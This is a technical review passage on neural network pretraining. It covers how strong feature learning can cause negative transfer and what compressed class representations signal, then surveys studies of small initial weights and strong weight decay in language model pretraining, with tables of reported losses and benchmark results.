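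With very small initial weights, every hidden feature ends up as a multiple of b₁ · x. This is perfect for the source task, and the other directions vanish from the hidden layer. A linear probe for the target task can only rescale the one remaining feature, and the best it can do is to output cos θ × (b₁ · x). Its mean squared error is then

sin²θ

With n target examples and no noise in the labels, the expected error is sin²θ × (1 + 1/(n − 2)), so it stays above sin²θ however much target data is used.

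A network trained from scratch on the target task has no such limit. Without label noise, its error with n examples in d dimensions is about 1 − n/d, and reaches zero when n = d. Pretraining therefore gives a worse result than starting afresh, which is called negative transfer, when n/d exceeds cos²θ. With 500 dimensions and an angle of 60 degrees, the probe's error stays at about 0.75, and training from scratch is better once there are more than about 125 examples. At 30 degrees, the probe's error is about 0.25, and training from scratch is better above 375 examples.

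Adding an L2 penalty to the probe makes matters worse. As the number of examples grows, its error approaches

1 − cos²θ × (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)²

At 30 degrees, this rises from 0.25 without a penalty to 0.44 with λ = 1. The penalty shrinks the one useful feature and cannot restore the missing ones.

Fine-tuning the whole network often works better than training a probe on its frozen features. At θ = 45 degrees with 375 examples, the error is about 0.50 for the probe, 0.25 for training from scratch and 0.15 for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning beats training from scratch whenever θ is below 60 degrees and there are fewer examples than dimensions. A network whose frozen features are poor for a new task can therefore still adapt well to it with further training.

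Tahir and colleagues found a similar pattern in two-layer ReLU networks. The target was a network of 100 neurons, and in one experiment the source task used only 10 of them. Fully rich networks pretrained on this task transferred poorly at nearly every size of target dataset. Adding a penalty that held the weights near their random starting values during pretraining kept some of the random features, and with the right penalty strength the negative transfer disappeared. They chose this strength by its error on the target task, so the result shows that a good intermediate setting exists but not how to find it in advance.

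Ordinary weight decay would erase the random features that helped in this experiment. The result therefore supports limiting feature learning during pretraining, but gives no reason to expect the same benefit from stronger weight decay.

### Compressed classes as a warning sign

If specialised features cause the failure, signs of it might be visible in the training data. In a 2026 follow-up, Chou and colleagues looked for these signs in five families of image networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each network and optimiser, they tried every combination of four learning rates and four weight decay coefficients, with three seeds each. Training accuracy was always above 99%, and test accuracy was between 88% and 95%. They then trained linear probes on CIFAR-100 and, for some networks, on shrunken ImageNet images.

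Networks with similar ID accuracy could differ greatly in probe accuracy. The effective dimension and effective utility of the CIFAR-10 classes predicted much of the difference. Effective dimension is a version of D that gives more weight to the points that matter for separating the classes. Effective utility is low when a network has compressed its classes more than is needed to separate them. Networks with low values of either tended to have poor probe accuracy. Across the runs with SGD, Chou and colleagues report correlations of 0.68 to 0.95 between effective dimension and probe accuracy, depending on the architecture, compared with 0.12 to 0.76 for ordinary CIFAR-10 accuracy.

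A low dimension is a warning sign, even though it makes the training classes easier to separate. A high dimension is not good in itself, since untrained networks also have one and their features are poor. The measure is informative only when comparing networks that have learned the training task about equally well.

The study's reported correlations pool results across learning rates and decay strengths, so they do not show whether stronger weight decay lowered the effective dimension or the probe accuracy. Stronger decay often lowers the rank of weight matrices, but this rank is a different quantity from the dimension of a class's cloud.

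Chou and colleagues also applied their measures to 20 network architectures for which the PyTorch library offers an older set of weights and a newer set that is more accurate on ImageNet. They trained linear probes on nine other image datasets, including flowers, cars and skin lesions. In one small network, RegNet_Y 1.6GF, the newer weights raised ImageNet accuracy from 77.95% to 80.88% but lowered effective dimension from 11.06 to 8.60 and probe accuracy on cars from 53.89% to 40.58%.

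Choosing the weights with higher dimension and utility picked the better probe in 92 of 126 comparisons (73%). Chou and colleagues' published accuracies imply that choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have done so in about 32% of the same comparisons. They report 37%, but that figure covers all 20 architectures, including those where their own measures were inconclusive.

The measures predicted poorly for the largest vision transformers, with one of nine predictions correct for ViT-H and four of nine for ViT-L. The newer weights also came from training recipes with different augmentation and regularisation, so the drop in probe accuracy has no single known cause. When the researchers further trained the whole networks instead of only a probe, the older and newer weights eventually reached similar accuracy.

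### Strong feature learning is not the same as useful features

A network can change its features a great deal without learning anything useful. Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, separate the strength of feature learning from the quality of the features. They define quality as

error of the tangent kernel model − error of the trained network

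where the tangent kernel model uses the fixed features that the network had before training. Quality is positive if the learned features generalise better than the original ones.

The main test compares networks trained on true labels with networks trained on shuffled ones. Shuffled labels contain no rule, so a measure that tracks useful learning should differ between the two, but most existing measures of feature-learning strength did not. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the change in the tangent kernel and the number of last-layer features the network relied on were similar in both cases.

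In fully connected networks learning an artificial function, the kernel did change more with true labels than with shuffled ones once there were about 3,000 training examples. When Göring and colleagues multiplied the network's output by 100, which makes training lazier, this difference disappeared, but the test error on the true task hardly changed. In another experiment with 20,000 examples, a network trained on shuffled labels had a test loss of 6.4 and one trained on true labels had a test loss of 0.0000002, yet the last layer of the network trained on shuffled labels looked more like the result of strong feature learning.

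The shuffled-label result is compatible with the 6-point effect that Yeom and colleagues found. The shuffled-label test changes the data and checks whether feature-learning strength reflects the change, whereas Yeom and colleagues keep the data fixed and change the strength. The output-scaling result comes closer to contradicting their finding, because a large change in strength made little difference to ID error, but it comes from one artificial task. Göring and colleagues did not test OOD data, but their results mean that a measured increase in feature learning is not evidence of better generalisation unless accuracy also improves.

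### When ID accuracy gives warning

For corrupted images, ID accuracy is a useful guide, although Chou and colleagues note that it does not always work.

ID accuracy can be a misleading guide to performance on new classes, because it may still be rising with stronger feature learning when probe accuracy has begun to fall. Among the shifts tested on the same networks, accuracy on new classes is therefore the first to fall when feature learning becomes too strong. The evidence for this ordering comes from one sweep over two architectures. The ID peak that Yeom and colleagues found would be consistent with it if the inverse scale factor in the 2025 study is 1 divided by their multiplier c. Probe accuracy would then start to fall at about the default strength, while ID accuracy would keep rising until feature learning was considerably stronger.

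ID accuracy is also of little use for detecting poor generalisation when several rules fit the training data, as in the bracket task, or when the errors fall on a rare group, as in CelebA. In such cases, the only reliable check is to test the network on the kind of unfamiliar data it will be used on. For new classes, engineers can build such a test before deployment by leaving some classes out of training and fitting a probe to them.

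## Small initial weights in language model pretraining

Language models learn to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Researchers usually judge pretraining by validation loss or its exponential, perplexity, which both measure in-distribution (ID) performance.

In their 2025 paper, Zhang and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 Medium, a transformer with about 350 million parameters, on 40 billion tokens from SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, code and other text. Some runs used only the GitHub code, and others added Wikipedia. Smaller initial weights gave lower perplexity on both datasets.

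### A gain that fades as models grow

In 2026, Hang and colleagues tested whether this advantage holds in larger models. They trained transformers of four sizes on 36 billion tokens of Chinese and English text, a quarter of it mathematics, and compared the default γ = 0.5 with γ = 1, which gives smaller initial weights. The smaller weights lowered the validation loss at every size, but the reduction was about 0.05 for the 0.1-billion-parameter model and only 0.003 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. These reductions correspond to 5% and 0.3% lower perplexity.

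They trace the decline to two parts of the standard architecture. One is the normalisation step before each block, which replaces each internal signal hᵢ with

hᵢ / √(mean of h² + ε)

where ε is a small constant, commonly 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. (It is separate from the ε in AdamW.) At the start of training, the signals entering the first block are token embeddings with variance d^(−2γ). At width 2048, this variance is 1/2048 for γ = 0.5 but 1/2048² for γ = 1, which is about 40 times smaller than ε. The constant then dominates the denominator, and the signals stay well below their intended size of 1:

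| γ | Variance before normalisation | Typical size afterwards, ε = 10⁻⁵ | Typical size afterwards, ε = 10⁻¹² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.15 | 1.00 |

The problem is milder in narrow models. At width 768, the width of the 0.1-billion-parameter model, the size after normalisation is 0.38 for γ = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹² in the 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced the loss by about 0.038 at γ = 1 and by 0.001 at γ = 0.5.

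The other obstacle is the attention sink. An attention head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1, and in many trained transformers the first token gets a large share regardless of what it is. In the 1.5-billion-parameter models, this share was on average 0.11 higher at γ = 1 than at γ = 0.5. Hang and colleagues added gated attention, which multiplies each head's output by values between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input. A gated head can contribute little without putting its attention on an uninformative token. With ε already at 10⁻¹², gating reduced the loss by about 0.047 at γ = 1 and 0.004 at γ = 0.5. The gates add about 150 million parameters, but the extra size cannot explain the improvement at γ = 1, because the γ = 0.5 model had the same gates and barely improved.

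Together, these figures widen the gap between the two initialisations from 0.003 to about 0.08. Hang and colleagues estimate that small initial weights then help as much as a 79% increase in model size. They used one peak learning rate for each model size, so part of the gap could arise because that rate happened to suit γ = 1 better. They also report no repeated runs, which matters more for a gap of 0.003 than for one of 0.08.

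The same pattern appeared in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many parallel subnetworks. Hang and colleagues trained two of these models on 100 billion tokens each, one with 1.5 billion parameters (0.25 billion active for any token) and one with 3 billion (0.5 billion active). Small initial weights clearly helped the smaller model but helped the larger one less, until they lowered ε and added gating. Width cannot fully explain the decline in benefit, because the larger model is only 768 wide, the same as the small dense model that gained the most.

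### Why the weights can be too small

A transformer starts with the embedding e of each token, and every layer adds an update to it. If the updates are tiny, the untrained network passes its input through almost unchanged. Hang and colleagues calculate the size of the updates relative to the embedding in four steps:

1. The entries of e have typical size d^(−γ), so e has length d^(1/2−γ).
2. Normalisation brings the entries to a size of about 1, which makes the length d^(1/2).
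3. Each random weight matrix multiplies the length by about d^(1/2−γ). A block has two such matrices, so its update has length d^(3/2−2γ).
4. Dividing by the length of e gives d^(1−γ).

At width 2048, the updates are about 45 times as long as the embedding for γ = 0.5, the same length for γ = 1, and about a seventh as long for γ = 1.25. The ratios measured in real models followed the formula. The loss improved as γ rose from 0.5 to 1 and got worse above 1, so Hang and colleagues recommend γ = 1 as a default.

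This recommendation depends on the embeddings shrinking along with the other weights. If their entries have a fixed typical size s, the ratio of updates to embeddings in step 4 becomes d^(1−2γ)/s. For s = 1, the two are about the same length at γ = 0.5, the usual default. Many models use large embeddings. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that multiplies its embeddings by √d, giving entries of about 0.5, and notes that Grok-1, Grok-2 and the first two generations of Gemma use the same multiplier. With entries fixed at 0.5 and a width of 2048, γ = 1 would make the updates about a thousandth of the length of the embeddings.

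### Reasoning or recall?

Hang and colleagues argue that small initial weights help most with reasoning. They tested their 1.5-billion-parameter models, with both architectural changes, on eight benchmarks:

| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 2.70 | 7.60 | 4.90 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a plausible continuation | 38.74 | 43.38 | 4.64 |
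| TriviaQA | Recall of facts | 8.80 | 13.00 | 4.20 |
| MATH500 | Competition mathematics | 6.00 | 10.00 | 4.00 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 25.32 | 27.11 | 1.79 |
| ARC-C | School science | 27.28 | 29.01 | 1.73 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning puzzles | 28.18 | 29.50 | 1.32 |
| SocialIQA | Everyday social situations | 40.17 | 40.22 | 0.05 |

These gains do not show that smaller initial weights help reasoning more than memory. Scores on TriviaQA, the clearest test of recall, rose about as much as those on the two mathematics tests and three times as much as those on BBH. The mathematics scores rose more in relative terms, with GSM8K nearly tripling, but they started very low. Zhang and colleagues warned that favouring rules might weaken memorisation, but these results show no sign of that. A simpler explanation is that the γ = 1 model is better at predicting text in general. Researchers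 could test for a specific effect on reasoning by training the γ = 0.5 model to the same validation loss as the γ = 1 model and then comparing the two.

The benchmarks are also an uncertain test of OOD performance. Their questions have a different format from most training text, but the training data contain 9 billion tokens of mathematics and 9 billion of Wikipedia, which cover much of the same material. The benchmarks did not test a type of problem deliberately held out of training, unlike the synthetic reasoning tasks, which held out pairs of operations. Some scores are close to chance, such as 25% on MMLU, which offers four answers per question.

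The token-level analysis looks for the gain in ordinary text. For each of 4 billion validation tokens, Hang and colleagues compared the probabilities that the small-initialisation and default models gave to the correct token, using

2(p_small − p_default) / (p_small + p_default)

Most tokens changed little or became slightly less likely, while a minority became much more likely. When the researchers sorted the tokens into ten groups by the two models' average loss, the gain was largest for moderately to highly difficult tokens, not the hardest. They describe the hardest tokens as mostly noise or rare symbols, and the moderately to highly difficult ones as requiring reasoning from context. For example, in a short derivation about a quadratic function, the derivative and the critical point became more likely.

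Part of this pattern follows from the measure. A token that the default model already gives a probability of 0.98 cannot score above 0.02, while one that rises from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.67. Unpredictable tokens cannot improve much either, so almost any better model would gain most on moderately difficult tokens. Such a token may also be a name or date that the model has to remember. Running the same analysis on a larger model with default initial weights would show whether the pattern is specific to small initial weights.

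### From low complexity to high

The weights developed differently under the two initialisations. At γ = 1, the stable rank of the weight matrices dropped steeply and then climbed. Their rows aligned into a few groups and later spread out again, as expected from condensation. At γ = 0.5, the stable rank started equally high and declined slowly, with no early phase of strong alignment. Hang and colleagues suggest that the γ = 1 model first fits the data with as few rules as possible and adds complexity only when necessary.

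As in the task with four letter operations, randomness left over from the initial weights could explain part of the difference. Both models start with the same stable rank, because multiplying a matrix by a constant does not change it, but training outweighs the random start sooner at γ = 1. With AdamW and the 1.5-billion-parameter model's peak learning rate of 0.0002, moving a weight by its typical starting size takes at least two or three steps at γ = 1 and about 110 at γ = 0.5. Leftover randomness does not explain why the stable rank rises again at γ = 1, so that rise is better evidence that the model grows more complex.

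How long the random start lasts also depends on weight decay, and the 2026 paper does not give its decay coefficient. An earlier paper from the same group varied both settings. Hang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning Ability of LLMs*, trained models of 180 million parameters on 40 billion tokens, and their average benchmark scores included these:

| λ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 |
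|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 31.9 | 31.8 |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 1 | 35.4 | 35.5 | 35.2 |

Making the initial weights smaller than the default gained half a point at λ = 0.1 and nothing at the other two weight decay strengths. At λ = 1, even very large initial weights did no harm, and the weights ended up at a similar size whatever γ was. Both results would be expected if strong decay erases the initial weights. The group changed γ and λ together in its larger models, with 0.9 and 2.4 billion parameters, so those results can't isolate the effect of small initial weights.

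The 2025 paper also argues for keeping γ, rather than the standard deviation, fixed as models grow. Compared with γ = 0.5, a fixed standard deviation of 0.02 gave lower loss in small models but higher loss in large ones. It is doubtful that the fixed standard deviation explains the higher loss, because the largest model was only 1,920 wide. At that width, γ = 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 0.023, so most of the model's matrices started at nearly the same scale under both rules.

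### Evidence from other groups

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), by Huawei's Pangu Team, comes closest to an independent replication, using a much larger model. The model is a 135-billion-parameter transformer with width d = 12,288 and L = 94 layers. Its "TinyInit" scheme uses a standard deviation of √(1/(2dL)), or 0.00066, which corresponds to γ of about 0.78. After 102 billion tokens, the model did better than one with a conventional initialisation on six of seven tests. It scored 50.2% against 47.3% on MMLU and 52.4% against 47.6% on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, while scores on a group of basic Chinese tests were level.

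TinyInit changed the relative scales of the matrices as well as their overall scale. The conventional scheme started most matrices at a scale of 0.0057, but those that produce each layer's update at 0.00059. TinyInit gave them all the same scale by making the first group almost nine times smaller and the second slightly larger. The Pangu Team suspects that TinyInit helps because of this consistency.

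The comparison also ended early in training, after 102 billion tokens. If it used the learning rate and weight decay of the main run, about 80% of each initial weight would have remained at that point. Over the first 7.4 trillion tokens of the main run, ηλT is about 6, which leaves under 1% of each initial weight. The early advantage could shrink as the initial weights disappear.

Pangu Ultra avoids the imbalance that γ = 1 is meant to correct. It normalises both the input and the output of every block, so the size of the updates does not depend on the initial weights. If the updates are independent, the entries of their sum start at about 0.52, calculated from the published constants, compared with 0.5 for the embeddings. Pangu Ultra therefore starts with almost exactly the balance that Hang and colleagues recommend, but with a different γ.

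Other developers have moved towards larger initial weights to make training more stable. An earlier version of OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, started the output matrices of later layers at smaller values. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), its successor initialises every weight with a standard deviation of 0.02. In a test with a shortened warm-up (the period when the learning rate rises from near zero), this removed the spikes in the loss, although the model learned slightly more slowly. *SIGMA* (2025) also reports smoother training with one standard deviation for all weights than with smaller initial values in the output matrices. Both experiments are evidence against shrinking some layers more than others, but neither tests shrinking all layers equally. Pangu Ultra's result also favours a uniform scale.

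Small weights can cause instability even when the scale is uniform. In 2025, Hang and colleagues saw severe loss spikes in their 2.4-billion-parameter model at γ = 1 and λ = 1. They settled on γ = 0.58 with extra normalisation, which raised the average benchmark score only from 50.4 to 50.9. One possible cause is that very small embeddings produce large gradients in the early layers. According to the OLMo 2 report, this happens because the derivative of a normalisation step is inversely proportional to the size of its input. A longer warm-up may help. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compared standard deviations of 0.006 and 0.02 for the initial weights of a 210-million-parameter model. The smaller value gave much worse results when the warm-up was very short, though larger batches reduced the gap.

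Recent models differ widely in the initial scale they use:

| Model | Width | Standard deviation | Multiple of default, m | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion parameters | 4,096 | 0.02 | 1.28 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion | 7,168 | 0.006 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| 2.4-billion-parameter model from 2025 | 3,200 | 0.0093 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Pangu Ultra, 135 billion | 12,288 | 0.00066 | 0.07 | 0.78 |
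| 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2026 | 2,048 | 0.00049 | 0.02 | 1 |

The DeepSeek value comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), and Arcee's Trinity Large also uses half the default. Neither report compares this choice with the default, so these models are evidence that pretraining works with moderately small initial weights, but not that it works better. The direct evidence for γ = 1 covers only dense models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to about 24 training tokens per parameter, compared with nearly 100 for Pangu Ultra.

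## Strong weight decay in language model pretraining

Studies since 2025 report better results in language model pretraining with weight decay (λ) up to 32 times the usual 0.1. Most report held-out loss, an in-distribution measure, and one measures plasticity, the ability to learn new tasks. Few results concern accuracy on unfamiliar data without further training.

### A worse base model can become the better tuned one

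Han and colleagues pretrained models of two open designs, Llama-2 and OLMo-2, with several values of λ. They trained most of the models on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for a given amount of computation, and one group on 140. They then fine-tuned the models, training them further on a smaller dataset for one task. Six of the twelve tasks required written-out reasoning in areas such as mathematics and medicine, five tested language understanding and common sense, and one taught the model to respond safely to harmful requests. The last column of the table gives the best λ for the reasoning tasks.

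| Model | Tokens per parameter | Values of λ tried | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 20 | 11 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1.5 billion | 140 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In every group, the best λ after fine-tuning was above the default of 0.1. In four of the five groups, it was also higher than the λ that gave the lowest pretraining loss. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter group, which contains only three models. For that group and for OLMo-2 at 20 tokens per parameter, the best λ after fine-tuning was the highest one tried, so the true optimum could be higher.

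The clearest reversal is in the group with 140 tokens per parameter. The pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at λ = 0.3 and 2.706 at λ = 1.0, so the strongest decay raised perplexity by about 10%. Yet both models with stronger decay did noticeably better on the reasoning tasks after fine-tuning. The λ = 0.1 model came from an earlier project, so some other difference in training could have contributed. But the two smaller Llama-2 groups, which Han and colleagues trained entirely themselves, also contain a reversal, in which λ = 1.0 gave a higher pretraining loss than λ = 0.5 but better results after fine-tuning.

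The benefit seems to hold across learning rates. Han and colleagues pretrained nine more OLMo-2 models with three learning rates and three values of λ, and stronger decay gave better fine-tuned models at each rate. They also fine-tuned four of the original models on two mathematics datasets with 27 combinations of learning rate, decay and batch size. Across these 216 runs, stronger decay in pretraining again led to better results.

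Each pretraining setting has only one model, so chance differences between runs could affect the exact optimum. Plasticity is measured by the final score after fine-tuning, not the improvement, so a model that starts out better can look more plastic. This is unlikely to explain the reversal at 140 tokens per parameter, where the models with stronger decay started out worse. The reasoning tests mostly resemble the fine-tuning data, so they measure how well a model learns a task rather than how it handles a different one.

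### Features, attention and overfitting

Han and colleagues looked for changes inside the pretrained models that might explain their better results after fine-tuning. They first trained linear probes to recognise whether a film review was positive and which of four topics a news article covered. Stronger decay generally gave higher probe accuracy at every layer and in all five groups. This held even in the group with 140 tokens per parameter, where stronger decay worsened the pretraining loss, so better language modelling alone does not explain the higher accuracy. Models with higher probe accuracy also tended to do better after fine-tuning.

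In the image experiments, by contrast, probe accuracy on new classes fell once feature learning became too strong. The results may differ because predicting varied text requires many more distinctions than sorting photographs into ten classes. Sentiment and topic also help predict the next word, so pretraining may not discard any information these probes use.

The attention matrices changed less uniformly. At the default λ = 0.1, the product of the query and key matrices and the product of the value and output matrices were both nearly full-rank, unlike in the smaller models that Kobayashi and colleagues studied. At λ = 1.0, the rank of the query-key product fell by about half, by their measure, while the value-output product stayed close to full rank. In the Llama-2 models, the rank of the value-output product collapsed only when λ exceeded 1.0, and performance dropped sharply at the same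 point. Han and colleagues suggest that a moderate reduction in rank stops the model from fitting noise in its pretraining data.

Stronger decay also reduced overfitting. For the OLMo-2 models at 20 tokens per parameter, the gap between held-out loss and training loss shrank steadily as λ rose. These models trained on each text only once, so the gap reflects how much the finished model retains of particular texts. Stronger decay makes each update fade sooner. At the peak learning rate, the fading time 1/(ηλ) is 25,000 steps for λ = 0.1, which is longer than the whole run of about 14,300 steps. For λ = 1.0, it is 2,500 steps.

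Any of these changes could help fine-tuning, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. Decay changes all three at once, and no group has more than about ten models. In one analysis of pretraining loss and fine-tuned accuracy, leaving out a single model could reverse the sign of the correlation. Models that were more plastic sometimes lost more of their earlier abilities during fine-tuning, but they still tended to score higher on general benchmarks afterwards.

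### Repeating a small dataset

The case for very strong weight decay comes mainly from training on the same text many times. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the compute used for pretraining quadruples. To simulate a future shortage of text, they limited the training data to 200 million tokens and allowed as many epochs as were useful.

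They first kept λ at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate and number of epochs for each model size. Too many epochs made the held-out loss rise, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was about 3.75. When they tuned λ as well, the best values were much higher:

| Parameters | Learning rate | Epochs | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.003 | 16 | 0.8 |
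| 300 million | 0.003 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 600 million | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.001 | 8 | 3.2 |

With these settings, the loss kept falling as the models grew. It followed

loss ≈ 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is the number of parameters in billions. Doubling the model therefore roughly halves its distance from 3.43, the estimated limit for an infinitely large model. The curve rests on only four model sizes, although the estimated limit varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. The 1.4-billion-parameter model matched the loss that the λ = 0.1 recipe would reach with about 2.1 times as much text, and this comparison does not need the extrapolation to infinite size.

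The paper's most striking figures come from ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained models. Ensembles lowered the estimated limit to 3.17, equivalent to 5.2 times as much text, and the best ensemble beat the best λ = 0.1 model by 9% on three benchmarks. These gains are not evidence for strong decay. Ensemble members generally worked best with half the decay and twice the epochs of a single model. Decay did not help when Kim and colleagues continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text.

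A study from June 2026 tested more combinations of model size and data. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tuned λ, the learning rate and the number of epochs for each combination. These were the best values of λ:

| Parameters | 100 million unique tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 140 million | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
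| 257 million | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 664 million | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 1.4 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

The best λ falls as the amount of available text grows, and rises with model size. Much of the rise offsets the larger models' lower learning rates, which make weight decay shrink the weights less. The smallest model used a learning rate of 0.01 and the largest 0.001. The three largest models all used 0.001, and their best λ differs by no more than a factor of two for a given amount of text.

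For a model with 257 million parameters and 100 million tokens, the loss was 3.88 at λ = 0.1 and 3.42 with the tuned settings. Stronger decay cannot take all the credit, because the tuned run also had a higher learning rate. Xu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with masked diffusion language models, which learn to fill in randomly hidden words. They changed only λ and took the lowest loss in each run:

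| Parameters | λ = 0.1 | Strong decay | Reduction in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.65 | 3.58 | 0.07 |
| 257 million | 3.60 | 3.48 | 0.12 |
| 664 million | 3.68 | 3.39 | 0.29 |

The benefit therefore grows with model size even when nothing else changes. Xu and colleagues also improved ordinary language models by masking (hiding) some of their input words during training. This lowered the largest model's loss by a further 0.03 and raised its score on one reading test by 10 points, but those gains came from the masking.

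### The cost of strong decay on fresh text

Strong decay reduces overfitting but can also stop a model from learning useful patterns. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, measured both effects in models with up to 1 billion parameters. In its simplest form, their formula for the loss is

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P × R × N/U

N is the number of parameters, U the number of unique tokens, R the number of extra passes after the first, and D = U(1 + R) the total number of training tokens. The first three terms are the standard scaling law for fresh text. E is the loss that remains however large the model and dataset are, and the next two terms are the loss added by limited model size and limited training. The last term is the loss added by overfitting, which grows with each extra pass and with the size of the model relative to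 its data.

Lovelace and colleagues fitted the formula separately for four values of λ:

| λ | Overfitting coefficient P | Loss floor E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0231 | 1.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.0129 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.0071 | 2.05 |
| 3.0 | 0.0008 | 2.79 |

Raising λ from 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, but it also raises the loss floor. A more flexible version, with exponents on R, N and U in the last term, fits the data better. For a model with 250 million parameters, its published constants give these losses:

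| Training text | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion tokens, once | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| 200 million tokens, 4 times | 3.30 | 3.33 |
| 200 million tokens, 8 times | 3.21 | 3.20 |
| 200 million tokens, 16 times | 3.41 | 3.18 |

On fresh text, strong decay (λ = 1.0) raises the loss by 0.14 compared with λ = 0.1, or about 15% in perplexity. On repeated text, the two settings give the same loss at about eight passes. With more passes, the loss rises at λ = 0.1 but keeps falling at λ = 1.0.

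A developer can also spend extra computation on a larger model instead of more passes. Lovelace and colleagues therefore calculated crossover budgets, the numbers of arithmetic operations above which stronger decay gives lower loss when each decay setting uses its own best model size and number of passes.

| Change in λ | 100 million unique tokens | 200 million | 400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 3.5 × 10¹⁷ | 9.0 × 10¹⁷ | 2.7 × 10¹⁸ |
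| 0.5 to 1.0 | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1.0 to 3.0 | 3.0 × 10¹⁸ | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | Not reached |

For 250 million unique tokens, the direct crossover from λ = 0.1 to λ = 1.0 is predicted at about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly enough to train a 350-million-parameter model for six passes. Lovelace and colleagues checked this prediction by training new models. Near the crossover, perplexity was 23.4 with λ = 0.1 and 22.9 with λ = 1.0. At about three times the budget, it was 23.1 with λ = 0.1 and 20.3 with λ = 1.0, so the extra computation helped mainly the models with strong decay. With 500 million unique tokens, the results were again close near the predicted crossover, and strong decay was clearly better at three times the budget.

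They used one learning rate and one batch size throughout, so strong decay might have raised the loss on fresh text less if they had retuned both for it. This matters because their result seems to contradict Han and colleagues, who found that λ between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest loss on fresh text at 20 tokens per parameter.

### How data supply and training length set the best λ

Most of this disagreement disappears after accounting for the number of tokens per training step. Lovelace and colleagues used 65,536, while Han and colleagues used about a million for their two smaller Llama-2 models, so the first setup takes 16 times as many steps to cover the same text. After also adjusting for the learning rates, λ = 0.1 in the first setup shrinks the weights about as much per token as λ = 1.3 in the 0.5-billion-parameter Llama-2 model.

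The results of an October 2026 study seem to conflict with the work on repeated text in a similar way. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on a billion unique tokens and tuned the batch size as well. At the best batch size, λ = 0.3 was best after one pass and remained so until the loss stopped improving after 20 passes. Xu and colleagues needed λ = 3.2 for a model of almost the same size, with the same learning rate and tokens per step, but they had only a tenth as much text. In their own grid, the best λ for this model fell from 3.2 to 0.8 when the text quadrupled, and the same trend would give about 0.3 at a billion tokens.

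The number of steps over which an update fades, 1/(ηλ), relative to the number of steps in one pass through the data, accounts for much of this variation. The next table compares the two for the λ with the lowest held-out loss, using peak learning rates for η.

| Run | Steps per pass | Best λ | Steps for an update to fade | In passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 0.5 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 9,500 | 0.5 | 8,000 | 0.84 |
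| Han and colleagues, 1.5 billion, 30 billion tokens | 14,300 | 0.6 | 4,200 | 0.29 |
| Han and colleagues, 1.5 billion, 210 billion tokens | 100,000 | 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.25 |
| Lovelace and colleagues, 0.25 billion, 5 billion tokens | 76,000 | 0.1 | 50,000 | 0.66 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.4 billion, 100 million tokens | 380 | 3.2 | 310 | 0.82 |
| Xu and colleagues, 1.4 billion, 400 million tokens | 1,530 | 0.8 | 1,250 | 0.82 |
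| Min, 1.5 billion, 1 billion tokens | 3,800 | 0.3 | 3,300 | 0.87 |

The best λ varies 32-fold, but the fading time it gives is always between a quarter of a pass and one pass. This explains why λ has to be high when text is scarce and each pass is short, and low in a long run on fresh text, which is one very long pass. Han and colleagues note that an earlier scaling study by Bergsma and colleagues also recommends weaker decay for longer runs.

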